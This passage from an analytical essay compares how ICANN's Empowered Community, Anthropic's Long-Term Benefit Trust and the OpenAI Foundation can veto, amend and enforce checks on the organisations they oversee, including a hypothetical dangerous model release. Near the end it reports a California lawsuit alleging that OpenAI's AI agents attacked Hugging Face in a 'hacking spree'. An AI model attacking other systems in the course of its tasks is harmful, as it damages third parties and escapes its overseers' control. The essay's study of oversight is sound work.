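Self-appointed boards have a longer record in Denmark, where foundations control many successful companies, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen examined such companies in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021), which Fried and Reiter cite. The Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints a majority of Novo Nordisk's directors, although the company also has public shareholders in Denmark and the United States. The foundation's control deters takeovers and makes campaigns by activist investors nearly impossible,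 which closes off the first route to amoral drift that Hart and Zingales described.

These companies therefore show that self-appointed guardians and outside investors can coexist. Fried and Reiter reply that the Danish foundations have little reason to quarrel with investors. One of the Novo Nordisk Foundation's objectives is to give its companies a stable basis for their commercial and research work. The others, such as supporting medical research, depend on a steady flow of cash from Novo Nordisk.

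Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg, whom Fried and Reiter cite, distinguish nonprofits that control a company to earn income from those that control one to hold it to a social purpose. They put Novo Nordisk's foundation in the first group and find that the company maximises its cash flows much as its competitors do.

The American chocolate maker Hershey fits the same pattern. A charitable trust controls it with about 80% of the votes, and the trustees' duty is to keep a school funded. They would breach that duty by choosing directors who put other goals ahead of profit. Some companies, such as Patagonia and Mozilla, do have a controlling body with broader aims, but they have no outside investors who could object.

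The Danish record is therefore more reassuring about overbearing guardians than about weak ones. Foundations can control listed companies for a long time without ruining their shareholders, at least when both want the company to prosper. Their success is little evidence of whether guardians would give up a large profit to protect the public, because the foundations' missions seldom require it. Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk are also famous partly because they succeeded, and a fair test should include foundation-owned companies that did not.

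Mature manufacturers also need less outside money than AI developers. Novo Nordisk sends cash to its foundation, whereas Anthropic raised nearly $120 billion from investors in November 2026 alone, counting its public offering and the private sale to technology companies. A foundation whose company funds itself mainly has to keep its votes, but guardians at an AI developer may also have to keep the confidence of potential investors.

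Like the Danish foundations, OpenAI's Foundation has a large stake in the company. The stake makes a repeat of the Ben & Jerry's case less likely, as Fried and Reiter suggest, but it also makes amoral drift more likely. Anthropic's trustees have no such stake, so the Danish experience is a poorer guide to how they would behave.

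## Which decisions the powers reach

A guardian can resist drift only on decisions its powers cover. ICANN's working group tried to specify those decisions in advance with a list of vetoes. Anthropic's lawyers left the decisions with the board and changed who elects it. Morley and colleagues describe the Trust as a way to fine-tune an ordinary public benefit corporation.

### A list of vetoes or a say over the board

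The argument for a power to choose directors, rather than to veto listed decisions, is that nobody has to predict which decisions will matter. For example, a list of vetoes written for an AI company in 2015 would probably not have mentioned chatbots.

The Empowered Community can reject only the ten kinds of decision named in ICANN's Bylaws. Six concern the IANA functions, and the other four are ICANN's general budget, its operating plan, its strategic plan and Standard Bylaw amendments. The community can't reject contracts with the companies that run top-level domains, the board's choice of president, or the fees ICANN charges, which the board sets after a public consultation.

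The budget veto makes up for some of these gaps, because most new activities cost money. If the board raised fees to pay for a new programme, the community could reject the budget that funded it.

The table compares the three bodies. "Indirect" means that the holder has to persuade or replace directors, who then make the decision themselves.

| Power | Empowered Community | Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI Foundation |
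|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one director | Direct, except for the president | Direct for the four it elects, none for the other three | Direct |
| Remove the whole board | Direct, except for the president | None, though it can remove a majority | Direct |
| Reject a budget or plan | Direct | Indirect | Indirect |
| Stop a single operational decision | Indirect | Indirect | Direct on safety and security, otherwise indirect |
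| Obtain documents | Direct, but mainly accounts and minutes | Direct, with exceptions | Direct for the safety committee's chair |

The Trust has direct power over only one decision in the table, which is who sits in four of the board's seats. The Foundation can halt a model's release through its Safety and Security Committee. Neither the Trust nor the Foundation has direct control over its company's spending.

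### When the community rejects ICANN's budget

A rejected budget counts as never having taken effect. ICANN's staff and board must consider the community's reasons and prepare a new budget, which the community can reject again. If no budget is in force when the financial year begins, the board must adopt a temporary caretaker budget, which the chief financial officer draws up under principles in the Bylaws.

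The caretaker budget keeps ICANN running roughly as before. It covers staff, rent, suppliers and public meetings already planned. It normally leaves out new offices, new agreements with governments and travel that can wait. It also funds the Empowered Community and the bodies that hear complaints against ICANN, so a board can't use a budget dispute to cut off its critics' funding.

The principle that overrides the others is that ICANN may not spend money on whatever led the community to reject the budget. The community cannot amend a budget, so if it objects to a new regional office, for example, it has to reject the entire budget. Everything except the office then continues under the caretaker budget, so the rejection works much like a veto over one item.

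A separate budget gives the IANA functions further protection. If the community rejects only the general budget, the board can't change IANA spending when it writes the replacement, so a dispute over travel costs, for example, shouldn't affect the people who maintain the root zone.

This arrangement suits a community that wants ICANN to spend less, but it does little for one that wants more spent on, say, security, because a budget based on current operations adds no money. The board can also spend outside any budget on unforeseen expenses that ICANN's mission requires, on existing legal obligations and on protecting ICANN from harm or waste. The board would struggle to call an expense unforeseen just after the community had rejected it, but the community might find it harder to stop spending under a contract signed before the dispute.

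ICANN may need the caretaker budget even when a challenge fails. According to the *Notice to the ASO Community on Rejection Action Petition Period* (2026) from RIPE NCC, the regional registry for Europe and the Middle East, petitions against the latest budget were due by 1 June. If one body had accepted a petition and another had supported it, the community would have had until 19 July to decide. ICANN's financial year starts on 1 July, so it would have begun the year on a caretaker budget even if the other three bodies had wanted to keep the board's version.

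Without a caretaker budget to fall back on, those two bodies could have left ICANN with no authority to pay its staff. The stakeholders who hold the veto depend on ICANN's work every day, as does everyone else who uses the internet. A board could therefore ignore a threat to reject the budget, knowing that the stakeholders would badly hurt themselves by carrying it out. The caretaker budget reduces the harm a rejection would do to the community, which makes the threat more credible.

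### A caretaker budget for an AI developer

If Anthropic's trustees could stop all the company's spending by rejecting its annual budget, they might do so to prevent a catastrophe, but not over a training run that merely worried them. Anthropic has committed roughly $800 billion to computing, much of it under multi-year contracts. After a rejection, the company would default on those contracts, fail to pay its engineers and cut off customers who rely on its models.

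A caretaker budget for an AI developer could cover salaries, suppliers, the running of existing models for customers, and security and safety research. It would suspend the disputed project and any new computing contracts. The company would still be paying for computers it had meant to use for the suspended project. As a rough sense of scale, if the $800 billion were spread evenly over ten years, 70 days of computing would cost about $15 billion. The company wouldn't waste all of that, since it could use many of the computers for other research or for its customers.

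The larger problem is that an AI developer's trustees would see an annual budget only after managers had signed the contracts that determined how fast the company could grow. ICANN's caretaker budget honours existing contracts, and a similar rule at an AI developer would protect most of its spending. To influence the pace of development, the trustees would need a say before the company signed its largest computing contracts, and a rule for what happens to existing capacity in the meantime.

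A budget veto would be even weaker against the release of a finished model, because the company has already paid for the training and can offer the model to customers on computers it already rents. To stop a release, an outside body needs power over the release itself or over the people who approve it.

### A dangerous model and a two-week deadline

Suppose an AI company decides to release a model in two weeks. Its evaluators have found that the model can help people with little training break into the systems that control power stations, and they judge it too dangerous to release. Management has read their report and thinks they are too cautious.

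#### Under ICANN's Bylaws

If the company had ICANN's Bylaws and five bodies of its own stakeholders, those bodies might not hear about the release in time. The board must normally publish its resolutions within two business days, but management has no such duty for decisions it takes alone. The evaluators' report would probably stay private too, because the inspection right covers accounts and minutes.

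A release isn't among the decisions the community can reject, so the stakeholders would have to look for another way to block it. The days in the table are counted from the start of each procedure.

| Route | Who can use it | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent reconsideration by a board committee | Anyone materially affected | About 15 days to a recommendation |
| Inspection of accounts and minutes | Any one Decisional Participant | 30 days, or longer if necessary |
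| Removal of one director or the whole board | The Decisional Participants, with the usual thresholds | No vote before day 49, final deadline on day 70 |
| Community request for reconsideration | Three Decisional Participants, with no more than one against | No vote before day 51, final deadline on day 72, and then the board's review |

Urgent reconsideration comes closest to meeting the deadline. If the board published its resolution on the Monday, an affected person would have until Wednesday to ask for urgent treatment. The committee would have until Friday to answer, and the applicant until the following Tuesday to complete the request. The committee should then make its recommendation within seven days, which means by the day after the release. The board could reject the recommendation.

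To get reconsideration, the applicant would also need to show that the decision contradicted ICANN's mission or policies, ignored important information or relied on false information. Managers who read the evaluators' report and disagreed with it have not clearly done any of these.

Removing directors would take much longer, even if all five bodies agreed on the first day. Each stage has a fixed length and must end before the next begins, so the earliest possible vote would come five weeks after the release. The procedure is quick mainly when a challenge fails. For example, the Empowered Community Administration's *Rejection Process Termination Notice* (2026) ended the At-Large Advisory Committee's petition within eight days.

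The best chance of stopping the release might be a review by an independent panel. Anybody directly harmed by a breach of the Bylaws can bring a case and ask a single emergency panelist to suspend the decision. The applicant must show that no later remedy could repair the harm, that the case at least raises serious questions, and that the balance of hardship is clearly in their favour. A model that could help people attack power stations might well meet the test on harm. But the applicant would also have to argue that the release broke the company's own rules, and the Bylaws set no deadline for the emergency ruling.

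#### At Anthropic

The trustees might not hear about the release either, because an ordinary release may not be among the major changes that entitle them to advance notice. They can ask for the evaluators' findings, but they have to know that the findings exist. If the matter had reached the board, a director they elected could tell them about it.

Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic's prospectus doesn't make clear who has the final say over releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker he had not seen an explicit requirement to defer to the board.

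If the trustees did find out, their quickest option would be to persuade the four directors they had elected to order a delay. Those four could outvote the other three as soon as the board met, perhaps within a few days. The order would legally bind the executives, unlike advice from the trustees.

If the four directors sided with management, the trustees would have to replace them. The trustees hold the only Class T share, so they could in principle remove directors within days, without a petition or forum. Finding successors would probably take longer. The new directors would have to understand a technical dispute almost at once, and all four would have to vote against managers who knew the model far better than they did. One of the four seats reportedly needs additional approval. If that approval came late, the chief executive could normally break a tie in favour of the release.

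Two weeks might be enough if the trustees heard on the first day and had candidates ready, but it would be very tight if they heard on the tenth day.

#### At OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation is in the strongest position. The chief executive would normally decide on the release, but Zico Kolter, the safety committee's chair, receives the same information as the company's directors. Paul Christiano also attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer, according to Stokel-Walker.

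The committee could halt the release on the day it found out, with no petition, waiting period or change of directors. If the chief executive went ahead anyway, he would break the commitments OpenAI made when it restructured, and the Foundation could replace any directors who let him.

Management's best way around the committee would be to keep the warning from reaching it. If the company's directors never saw the evaluators' report, Kolter's right to see what they see wouldn't help. The committee's members might also agree with management. Outsiders would find it hard to tell which had happened. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar who studies nonprofits, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well such companies are governed because they don't have to publish much.

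### Gaps and delays

OpenAI's committee does better in this case because someone foresaw the decision and gave the committee a written power to stop it. A narrow veto is quick to use and easy to understand, and it doesn't require dismissing anyone. But managers can sometimes avoid the veto by redescribing a decision, for example by calling a release a limited preview for selected customers or treating a cut in the testing budget as an ordinary commercial choice.

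Managers can less easily avoid a power over directors by relabelling a decision, because a board can take up any question whatever managers call it. But removing directors is a drastic response to one bad decision. Anthropic's trustees might have to dismiss four people, whom they or their predecessors chose, over a technical judgement on which experts disagree. They would be reluctant to do that, and managers would know it.

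Trustees can use their power over directors before a dispute as well as during one. Supporters of choosing directors could fairly argue that removal is only the last resort, because trustees who choose well will have directors who insist on hearing from the evaluators, and the dispute may never arise. But the trustees choose directors months or years before a particular release, without knowing what those directors will have to decide. Once the dispute has begun, the trustees can again only persuade the directors or replace them.

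How much this matters depends on how quickly the decision is made and whether anyone can reverse it. A company's research priorities develop over years, so replacing directors can still change them. ICANN's budget can wait 70 days because the caretaker budget covers the gap. A model's release can take two weeks or less. The company can later withdraw the model from its own service, but it can't undo an attack someone has already carried out with it.

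The arrangements at ICANN and OpenAI combine vetoes with power over directors, so directors who ignored a veto could lose their seats. Anthropic's Trust has only power over directors, so its influence on a release depends on whether managers must bring the decision to the board, and on how soon they do it.

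## Who can change or abolish the powers

OpenAI's safety committee could halt a dangerous model as soon as it learned of the danger, but only if nobody had already taken that power away. A company that wanted to escape such a check would do better to change it before a dispute arose, for reasons that sound administrative.

Making a check impossible to change would be a mistake too. Its designers will have got some things wrong, and Fried and Reiter's case against mission guardians rests largely on how hard it is to remove bad ones. Somebody has to judge whether a proposed change fixes a flaw in the check or lets the organisation escape it. ICANN leaves that judgement mainly to its stakeholders, and OpenAI leaves it to the Foundation and two state officials. At Anthropic, trustees, shareholders, founders and employees have all had some part in it.

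### Rejecting a change and approving one

ICANN's board has sixteen voting directors. It needs the votes of two-thirds of them, or eleven, to amend a Standard Bylaw, and three-quarters, or twelve, to amend a Fundamental Bylaw. One extra vote adds little protection, so nearly all the difference comes from what the community has to do after the board votes.

| | Standard Bylaw | Fundamental Bylaw |
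|---|---|---|
| Directors who must agree | 11 of 16 | 12 of 16 |
| The community's role | May reject the change | Must approve the change |
| If the community does nothing | The change takes effect | The change fails |

Under a right to reject, objectors have to notice a change and find two bodies to back a petition within four weeks. If the change needs approval, the board instead has to persuade three bodies that it is worth making. The difference matters most for dull technical changes that few people follow.

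The rule for amending Fundamental Bylaws is itself a Fundamental Bylaw. Otherwise the board could make amendments easier, then use the easier procedure to remove the community's powers. The community can't add to its powers on its own, since any such change also needs the votes of twelve directors.

The rule protects the community as a whole better than it protects any one member. Under the usual thresholds, twelve directors and three bodies could cut back the Empowered Community's powers even if a fourth body objected, as long as the fifth abstained, so the ALAC, for example, couldn't block such a change alone.

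### The amendments of 2026

On 3 May 2026 ICANN's board approved changes to two Fundamental Bylaws, Articles 17 and 18. Both provide checks on the IANA naming function, the part of ICANN's technical work that concerns top-level domains. Article 17 sets up the Customer Standing Committee, through which customers monitor how well PTI, an ICANN affiliate, performs the function. Article 18 requires a broader review of the same work every few years.

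ICANN (2026) published a transcript of the 11 June community forum in Seville on the changes. The committee has four members and needs all of them for a quorum, so a single absence can stop its work. The amendment to Article 17 would allow alternates and have reviewers examine the committee's effectiveness every five years instead of every three.

Article 18 already called for a review every five years, counted from the day the previous review convened. Samantha Eisner, a deputy general counsel at ICANN, explained that this left only about three and a half years between one review's recommendations and the start of the next. Under the amendment, the five years would run from the delivery of the previous review's final report.

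Both changes are modest, but they would make checks on ICANN's work less frequent. A board that could amend the articles alone might use the same efficiency argument to extend the interval from five years to ten. In this case the reviewers themselves proposed the changes, and the board adopted the wording that ICANN had put out for public comment.

ICANN's secretary notified the Empowered Community Administration on 11 May. The community chose to hold its forum at ICANN's next public meeting, and the five bodies then had 21 days, from 12 June to 2 July, to decide. The amendments would take effect at the end of the process if at least three of the five supported them, the usual threshold. Nobody at the forum opposed them, and Tripti Sinha, speaking for the board, expected the decision to be straightforward. Both amendments would still have lapsed if three of the bodies had not responded.

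Silence had the opposite effect when the ALAC petitioned against a Standard Bylaw amendment the same year, because the other four bodies could end the challenge by doing nothing.

Strong entrenchment makes even minor changes laborious. Two changes to a timetable and a rule about alternates needed a public consultation, approval from twelve directors, a forum and the support of three bodies, each with its own internal procedure. Lori Schulman, who attended the forum, asked whether alternates might rotate too often. Eisner replied that the details were in the committee's charter, which ICANN can update without the full process for changing the Bylaws.

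Splitting a committee's rules between a Fundamental Bylaw and a charter is sensible, but the charter is easier to change. The bylaw can guarantee that the committee exists, but the charter determines how well it works, so a board could weaken the committee by changing the charter.

### Three ways to amend Anthropic's Trust

Anthropic's lawyers also tried to combine commitment with room for correction. Morley and colleagues described a single set of amendment rules that covered the trust agreement, the company's charter and the main agreements between the Trust and the company. In 2023 there were three ways to make a change that could materially alter the Trust or its rights:

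- The trustees and the shareholders could agree to it.
- The trustees and the directors could agree to it, but only until the Trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board.
- A supermajority of shareholders could make the change without the trustees' consent.

The option to change the arrangement through the directors ended by February 2026 at the latest, when the Trust could elect four of the seven. The time limit protected shareholders by preventing trustees from electing a friendly board and then rewriting the arrangement with its help.

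The important exception is that a supermajority of shareholders can overrule the Trust, even though the Trust is meant to offset shareholders' power. Morley and colleagues called this "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees. They wrote that the required majority would grow as Anthropic gained experience and its technology became more powerful, but they did not give the percentages.

The exception is in tension with Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, in which the company promised the trustees "sufficient independence" to balance the public's interests with those of shareholders. But it does address Fried and Reiter's complaint about guardians whom nobody can remove. Fortune (2026) reports that Fried and Reiter consider Anthropic a better model than OpenAI but don't think it has resolved the underlying conflict between mission and profit.

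### Whether shareholders could make the Trust powerless

AI Lab Watch, a site that follows AI companies' safety practices, argued against the failsafe in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. The post said outsiders could not judge the safeguard without knowing how large the supermajority had to be. It added that even a high threshold might be easy to reach if a few investors, possibly Amazon and Google, held most of the shares.

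The trustees might also give way without a shareholder vote. If they expected shareholders to abolish the Trust after one unwelcome decision, they would have reason to avoid that decision. Outsiders would then see that the Trust had never been overruled and might take this as a sign of strength.

AI Lab Watch also concluded from Anthropic's refusal to publish the numbers that the terms were probably weak enough to embarrass the company. This is the least convincing part of the argument, because private companies keep many agreements confidential and secrecy is poor evidence of what they contain. But Anthropic was asking the public to trust the arrangement, and it could have released a percentage without revealing much else. AI Lab Watch wanted people to be able to see who could overrule the trustees, but did not argue that the trustees should have unlimited power.

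A later commenter on the post welcomed the news that the Trust would soon elect most of the board, but said the concern about investors remained. The commenter was right to separate the two issues, because electing four directors instead of one gives a trustee more power without making that power harder to take away.

A clause in one of Anthropic's earlier charters may show how large a vote was needed to change the Trust's powers. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes it as requiring either 85% of the general voting power or separate majorities of several classes, including 75% of most of the voting preferred stock. The 85% excluded the Trust's own votes and non-voting preferred stock. Investors without votes therefore couldn't have helped to reach it, however much of the company they owned, and anyone with just over 15% of the counted votes could have blocked that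 route.

It wasn't clear that this clause was the failsafe. AI Lab Watch thought Anthropic's public description would be odd and misleading if it referred to this clause, and suggested that Anthropic might have meant a provision in the trust agreement. In 2026 the Financial Times also reported a threshold of 85%.

loops, who read the charter in force shortly before the public offering, found no provision that let other shareholders override the Trust. The charter did allow the Class T share to become an ordinary share, but only with the Trust's consent and a supermajority of several other classes. loops concluded that any way of dismantling the Trust must be in the trust agreement, which was still private.

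The location matters because the charter protects the Class T share, whereas the trust agreement governs whoever holds it. If shareholders could not alter the share but could rewrite the trust agreement, they could change how the trustees are chosen, or the trustees' purpose, without amending the charter.

Delaware's corporation law also gives the Trust's Class T share some protection. A class of shares gets a separate vote on any charter amendment that would adversely change its special rights. The Trust holds the only Class T share, so the founders can't use their 50.1% of the general vote to remove the share's rights through an ordinary amendment. The board must also propose such an amendment first, and the Trust elects most of the board. Neither protection applies to changes in the trust agreement.

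### After the public offering

The reports of an 85% rule describe Anthropic before its offering and do not show whether the rule still exists. At least part of the old clause must have been changed or removed, because it depended on classes of preferred stock and the company now has only five classes of common stock. Any remaining override would be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic filed as Exhibit 99.1 to its registration statement, according to Rijo.

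If the override survived, its effect would depend on whose votes counted. If the founders' Class F votes counted, no supermajority could form without the founders, since everyone else has only 49.9% of the general vote. The override would then protect investors from the trustees only when the founders agreed. If Class F votes didn't count, anyone seeking to use the override would have to win over a large and scattered body of public shareholders, many of whom never vote.

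Lichtenberg notes that the Class T share, unlike Class F, has no expiry date. But Anthropic has planned for a future in which Class T no longer exists. KSL quotes the company as aiming to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". This flexibility would be useful if, for example, the trustees could no longer find competent successors, but the public would welcome it less if the changed circumstance were a dispute over an expensive safety decision.

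### The director whom employees can save

A separate check on the Trust took effect with the offering. It applies to one of the Trust's four seats, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. When the Trust nominates the "designated" director for this seat, or removes the director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and put it to a vote of Anthropic's employees.

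The Trust has a majority of only one seat, so the check can decide who controls the board. Suppose the trustees want the company to delay a model, but the designated director joins the three directors elected by the founders in voting against it, four to three. The trustees then try to replace the designated director. A disagreement about risk isn't misconduct, so the committee can refuse, and if the employees support the director, the majority against delay remains. The trustees could still replace the other three directors they elected, but that wouldn't change the vote because those three already support a delay.

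Mowshowitz says the founders can overrule the Trust with the employees' help, and in this situation he would be right. But the power is narrower than his wording suggests, because it covers one seat and, on this account, does not let the employees abolish the Trust or choose a director themselves. The founders would also need the nominating committee to withhold its approval. Daniela Amodei is a member, but she can't necessarily decide the committee's vote on her own.

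Anthropic's own description allows for the exception. The company told investors that the Trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" Anthropic's directors, and that employees' Class E shares vote on "certain limited matters".

There is a reasonable case for giving employees a vote. They understand the technology better than most trustees, and many of them joined the company because of its mission. If the trustees became careless or pursued a cause of their own, an employee vote would check them without depending on investors. But employees often own ordinary shares too, and they work for the managers on the other side of the dispute. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, the company's employees took his side.

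### OpenAI's charter and the memorandum

The OpenAI Foundation's powers are set out in several documents, some easier to change than others. OpenAI Group's charter gives the Foundation the right to appoint directors and requires directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. The memorandum with California backs up those provisions and adds promises about the Foundation itself, which a company's charter can't govern.

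| Provision | Where it is written | Who has to agree to a change |
|---|---|---|
| The Foundation's right to appoint the company's directors | Charter | The Foundation, after notice to the attorneys general |
| The company's mission | Charter | The Foundation, after notice to the attorneys general |
| Two directors who serve only the Foundation | Memorandum | The Foundation and California's attorney general |
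| Regular meetings with the attorney general's office | Memorandum | The Foundation and California's attorney general |
| Details of the safety committee's authority | A contract and a 2024 board resolution | Not public |

Delaware's rule on separate class votes protects OpenAI's Class N share as it does Anthropic's Class T. The Foundation's right to approve mergers adds protection that the rule may not give, because Delaware courts have sometimes let a company eliminate special shares through a merger without a separate vote of their holders. Its right to approve new voting stock stops OpenAI Group from giving other investors a say over the board while leaving the Class N share unchanged.

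Formally, investors and executives can't remove the Foundation's control without its consent. But most of the people who would give that consent are people the power is meant to restrain. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board. If they thought a weaker Foundation would help the company raise money, they could approve the change as directors of the company and then consent to it as directors of the Foundation. They would still be bound by their duties to the Foundation.

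ICANN's arrangement has less of this weakness because the five bodies that must approve a Fundamental Bylaw are separate from the twelve directors who propose it. The Trust is also separate from Anthropic's board.

At OpenAI, the attorneys general provide the independence that is otherwise missing. They are entitled to 21 days' notice of major changes, which gives them time to prepare a lawsuit but no veto. California has more power over the memorandum, because neither party can end it alone. Even if all eleven of the Foundation's directors wanted to drop the requirement for two directors who serve only the charity, they would need the California attorney general's agreement.

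The memorandum is therefore well protected against OpenAI alone, but not against a joint decision by OpenAI and the state to change it. Fried wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI sought such a change, and told Fortune that Altman "seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants". Both attorneys general hold elected office, and their successors may care less about the agreement or more about keeping a large employer in the state. NTIA's power over ICANN ended through much the same kind of joint decision.

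The public would have little chance to object to a change at OpenAI. OpenAI gives notice to the two attorneys general, who could negotiate new terms with the company and announce them after reaching agreement. ICANN's board, by contrast, has to put a Bylaw change out for public comment and defend it at an open forum before the community votes.

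## Who can enforce the powers in court

An organisation that can't change a guardian's powers can still ignore them. If nobody can then take it to court, the guardian depends on the organisation's goodwill. Google featured its motto "Don't Be Evil" in the prospectus for its 2004 public offering. Ortutay notes that the motto was not legally binding, and critics have accused the company of abandoning it. A shareholder who agreed with those critics could not have sued Google for breaking it.

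### ICANN and the community's right to sue

A committee such as the ALAC exists only inside ICANN, so ICANN might once have argued in court that the committee wasn't a legal person and couldn't sue. The Bylaws therefore make the Empowered Community a nonprofit association under California law, so it can sue in its own name without being a corporation. According to BTW Media, ICANN also recognises the association as a legal person and has agreed not to contest its standing by arguing that it isn't one.

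Suppose the community validly rejects ICANN's budget and the board spends money under it anyway. The community could first try mediation. The Empowered Community Administration would appoint people to represent the community and help choose the mediator. The mediator can't impose a settlement, so if the talks fail, the community can turn to the Independent Review Process, in which a panel from outside ICANN decides whether the board or staff broke the Bylaws or the articles of incorporation.

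The community can bring such a case only if enough of its five bodies agree to it. One body petitions, a second has to support the petition, and then at least three have to vote in favour, with no more than one against. Agreement should be easy to reach after a budget rejection, because at least four bodies have already voted against the budget. It is harder when the complaint concerns something the community has never voted on, such as a review that the board keeps postponing.

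The Bylaws treat the Empowered Community as materially affected by the actions it can challenge, so it doesn't have to prove harm as other claimants do. They also require ICANN to pay the community's legal costs in these challenges. Without that rule, its right to bring them would be of little use, because the Empowered Community can't own property and would have no money for lawyers.

The panel's decision is binding, and the community can ask a court to enforce it. The panel may not replace the board's reasonable business judgement with its own, which protects directors when the dispute is about whether a decision was wise. A board that ignored a valid rejection of its budget could hardly use that defence, because a rejected budget never takes effect.

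The community can usually go to court to enforce its removal of a director or recall of the board without going through a review first. These are the only powers that California law itself guarantees to a designator. The community can use removal as a last resort to enforce its other powers, for example if a board defied both the panel and a court.

Recall is too drastic a remedy for most breaches. To use it because ICANN had refused to show one body some minutes, for example, four of the five bodies would have to agree to dismiss fifteen directors. BTW Media concludes that the community is well equipped to deal with extreme misconduct, which might unite several bodies, but not with ordinary problems such as delays and poor explanations.

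### Who can sue at Anthropic

At Anthropic, the right to sue depends on who has failed to do what.

| Complaint | Who can bring it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic refuses to seat a director whom the Trust has elected | The Trust, as a shareholder |
| Anthropic withholds information it promised the trustees | The trustees, under their agreement with the company |
| The trustees break the trust agreement | Anthropic, or groups of large, long-standing shareholders |
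| The directors neglect the public benefit | Shareholders who together own enough shares |

The Trust is well placed to defend its own votes in court. Delaware law lets any shareholder ask the Court of Chancery, which specialises in company disputes, to decide whether a director was validly elected or removed. The Trust is a shareholder because it holds the Class T share, so it has much the same protection as the Empowered Community has when it removes a director.

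The arrangement is weaker when the trustees themselves fail in their duties. The Trust has no beneficiaries who could sue them, so its agreement gives that right to the company and to large, long-standing shareholders, as Delaware law allows. Morley and colleagues do not say how large a stake those shareholders need or how long they must have held it.

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* cites this clause as evidence that shareholders may have too much influence. The clause gives them less influence than it appears to, because it lets them enforce the agreement but not change it. Investors could accuse the trustees of ignoring profit, which the Trust's purpose requires them to consider, but they couldn't overturn a decision just because it was expensive.

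It would be more worrying if the trustees grew too friendly with investors and neglected the mission, because the parties entitled to sue them would be the company and the investors who were benefiting.

Shareholders can also sue Anthropic's directors for failing to balance profit against the public benefit. Now that the company is listed, a group can sue if it owns only $2 million of shares, or about 24,100 shares at the offering price. A thousand people could meet that threshold by buying $2,000 of shares each. The Trust can't bring this kind of case because it owns a single share with no claim on profits.

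The thousand shareholders would probably lose. The directors' duty is easy to meet, and under the Delaware Code their own shares do not by themselves count as a conflict of interest. Experts told Ortutay that Anthropic has wide leeway in measuring its benefit to society, so the shareholders would have to show that the directors had failed to meet a standard the company had largely set.

People who own no shares can't sue over Anthropic's mission, even though the company's stated aim is to benefit humanity. A practical reason is that if every beneficiary could sue, one group might claim that releasing a model had endangered them while another claimed that delaying it had denied them a medical treatment. Charities with broad purposes raise the same problem, which the law usually handles by letting a public official sue on everyone's behalf, but nobody has that role at Anthropic's Trust.

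### The attorneys general and OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation can go to court to defend its rights under OpenAI's Class N share. It also owns far more than the 2% of OpenAI Group that a shareholder needs to sue the directors over how they balance profit and the mission. But most of the Foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board, so they would be voting on whether to sue themselves.

The attorneys general don't have that conflict. California's attorney general is primarily responsible for ensuring that charities follow their articles of incorporation and for protecting their assets. This authority extends to charities formed in other states that do business or hold assets in California, including OpenAI's nonprofit. In a December 2024 letter, the office asked OpenAI how it planned to transfer assets out of its nonprofit and reminded it that those assets were "irrevocably dedicated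 to its charitable purpose" (quoted in San Jose Inside's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion to a For-profit Company*).

The 2025 memorandum also gave the attorney general a contract to enforce. If the Foundation broke it, he could sue in the San Francisco Superior Court, where both sides agreed to settle disputes. The memorandum names no penalty, so he would presumably ask the judge to order the Foundation to comply. OpenAI Group is not a party to the memorandum, so if its managers caused the breach, the Foundation would have to use its control over the company to correct it.

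He could also use charity law, because the memorandum preserves all his rights. He agreed not to object to the restructuring on condition that OpenAI had not left out any material fact. If OpenAI did leave one out, he could argue that his agreement no longer bound him. Attorneys general can generally ask a court to remove a charity's directors or recover misused assets. Reversing the restructuring would be much harder, now that investors have put tens of billions of dollars into the new company.

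Delaware's attorney general set out her conditions in a statement, and to enforce them she would rely mainly on her authority over charities formed in her state. She and California's attorney general had asserted their authority together in September 2025, when they wrote to OpenAI's board that the restructuring plan "is subject to review" to protect the nonprofit's mission and beneficiaries (Singer, Stempson and colleagues, 2025, *Too Much Chatter?*).

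Advocates who think OpenAI has broken its promises can only ask these officials to act. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations, had no contract of its own to enforce. In May 2026 it urged California's attorney general to revisit the agreement because of evidence that emerged in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (EyesOnOpenAI, 2026).

### California's lawsuit of November 2026

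California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since sued OpenAI over its models' attack on Hugging Face. He first opened a formal investigation and announced a subpoena for information in late September (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

The investigation led to a lawsuit against both the Foundation and OpenAI Group on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The "public nuisance" in Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) is a legal term for conduct that unreasonably interferes with the public's rights, such as polluting a river. The state has not yet proved these allegations.

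*California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) mentions neither the memorandum nor charity law. A state can accuse any company of deception or nuisance, whether or not a charity controls it, so the case may reveal little about how well the memorandum works. The case does show that Bonta is willing to sue a charity he supervises. But his position is awkward, because any money OpenAI had to pay would reduce the value of charitable assets he is supposed to protect.

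According to Johnson, the lawsuit also alleges that OpenAI obstructed the investigation and withheld the full range of incidents it knew about. The state says the company responded to subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and heavily edited copies of a few dozen messages. If so, the attorney general had not obtained the facts he wanted through either the subpoenas or the regular meetings OpenAI promised in the memorandum.

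### Musk v. OpenAI

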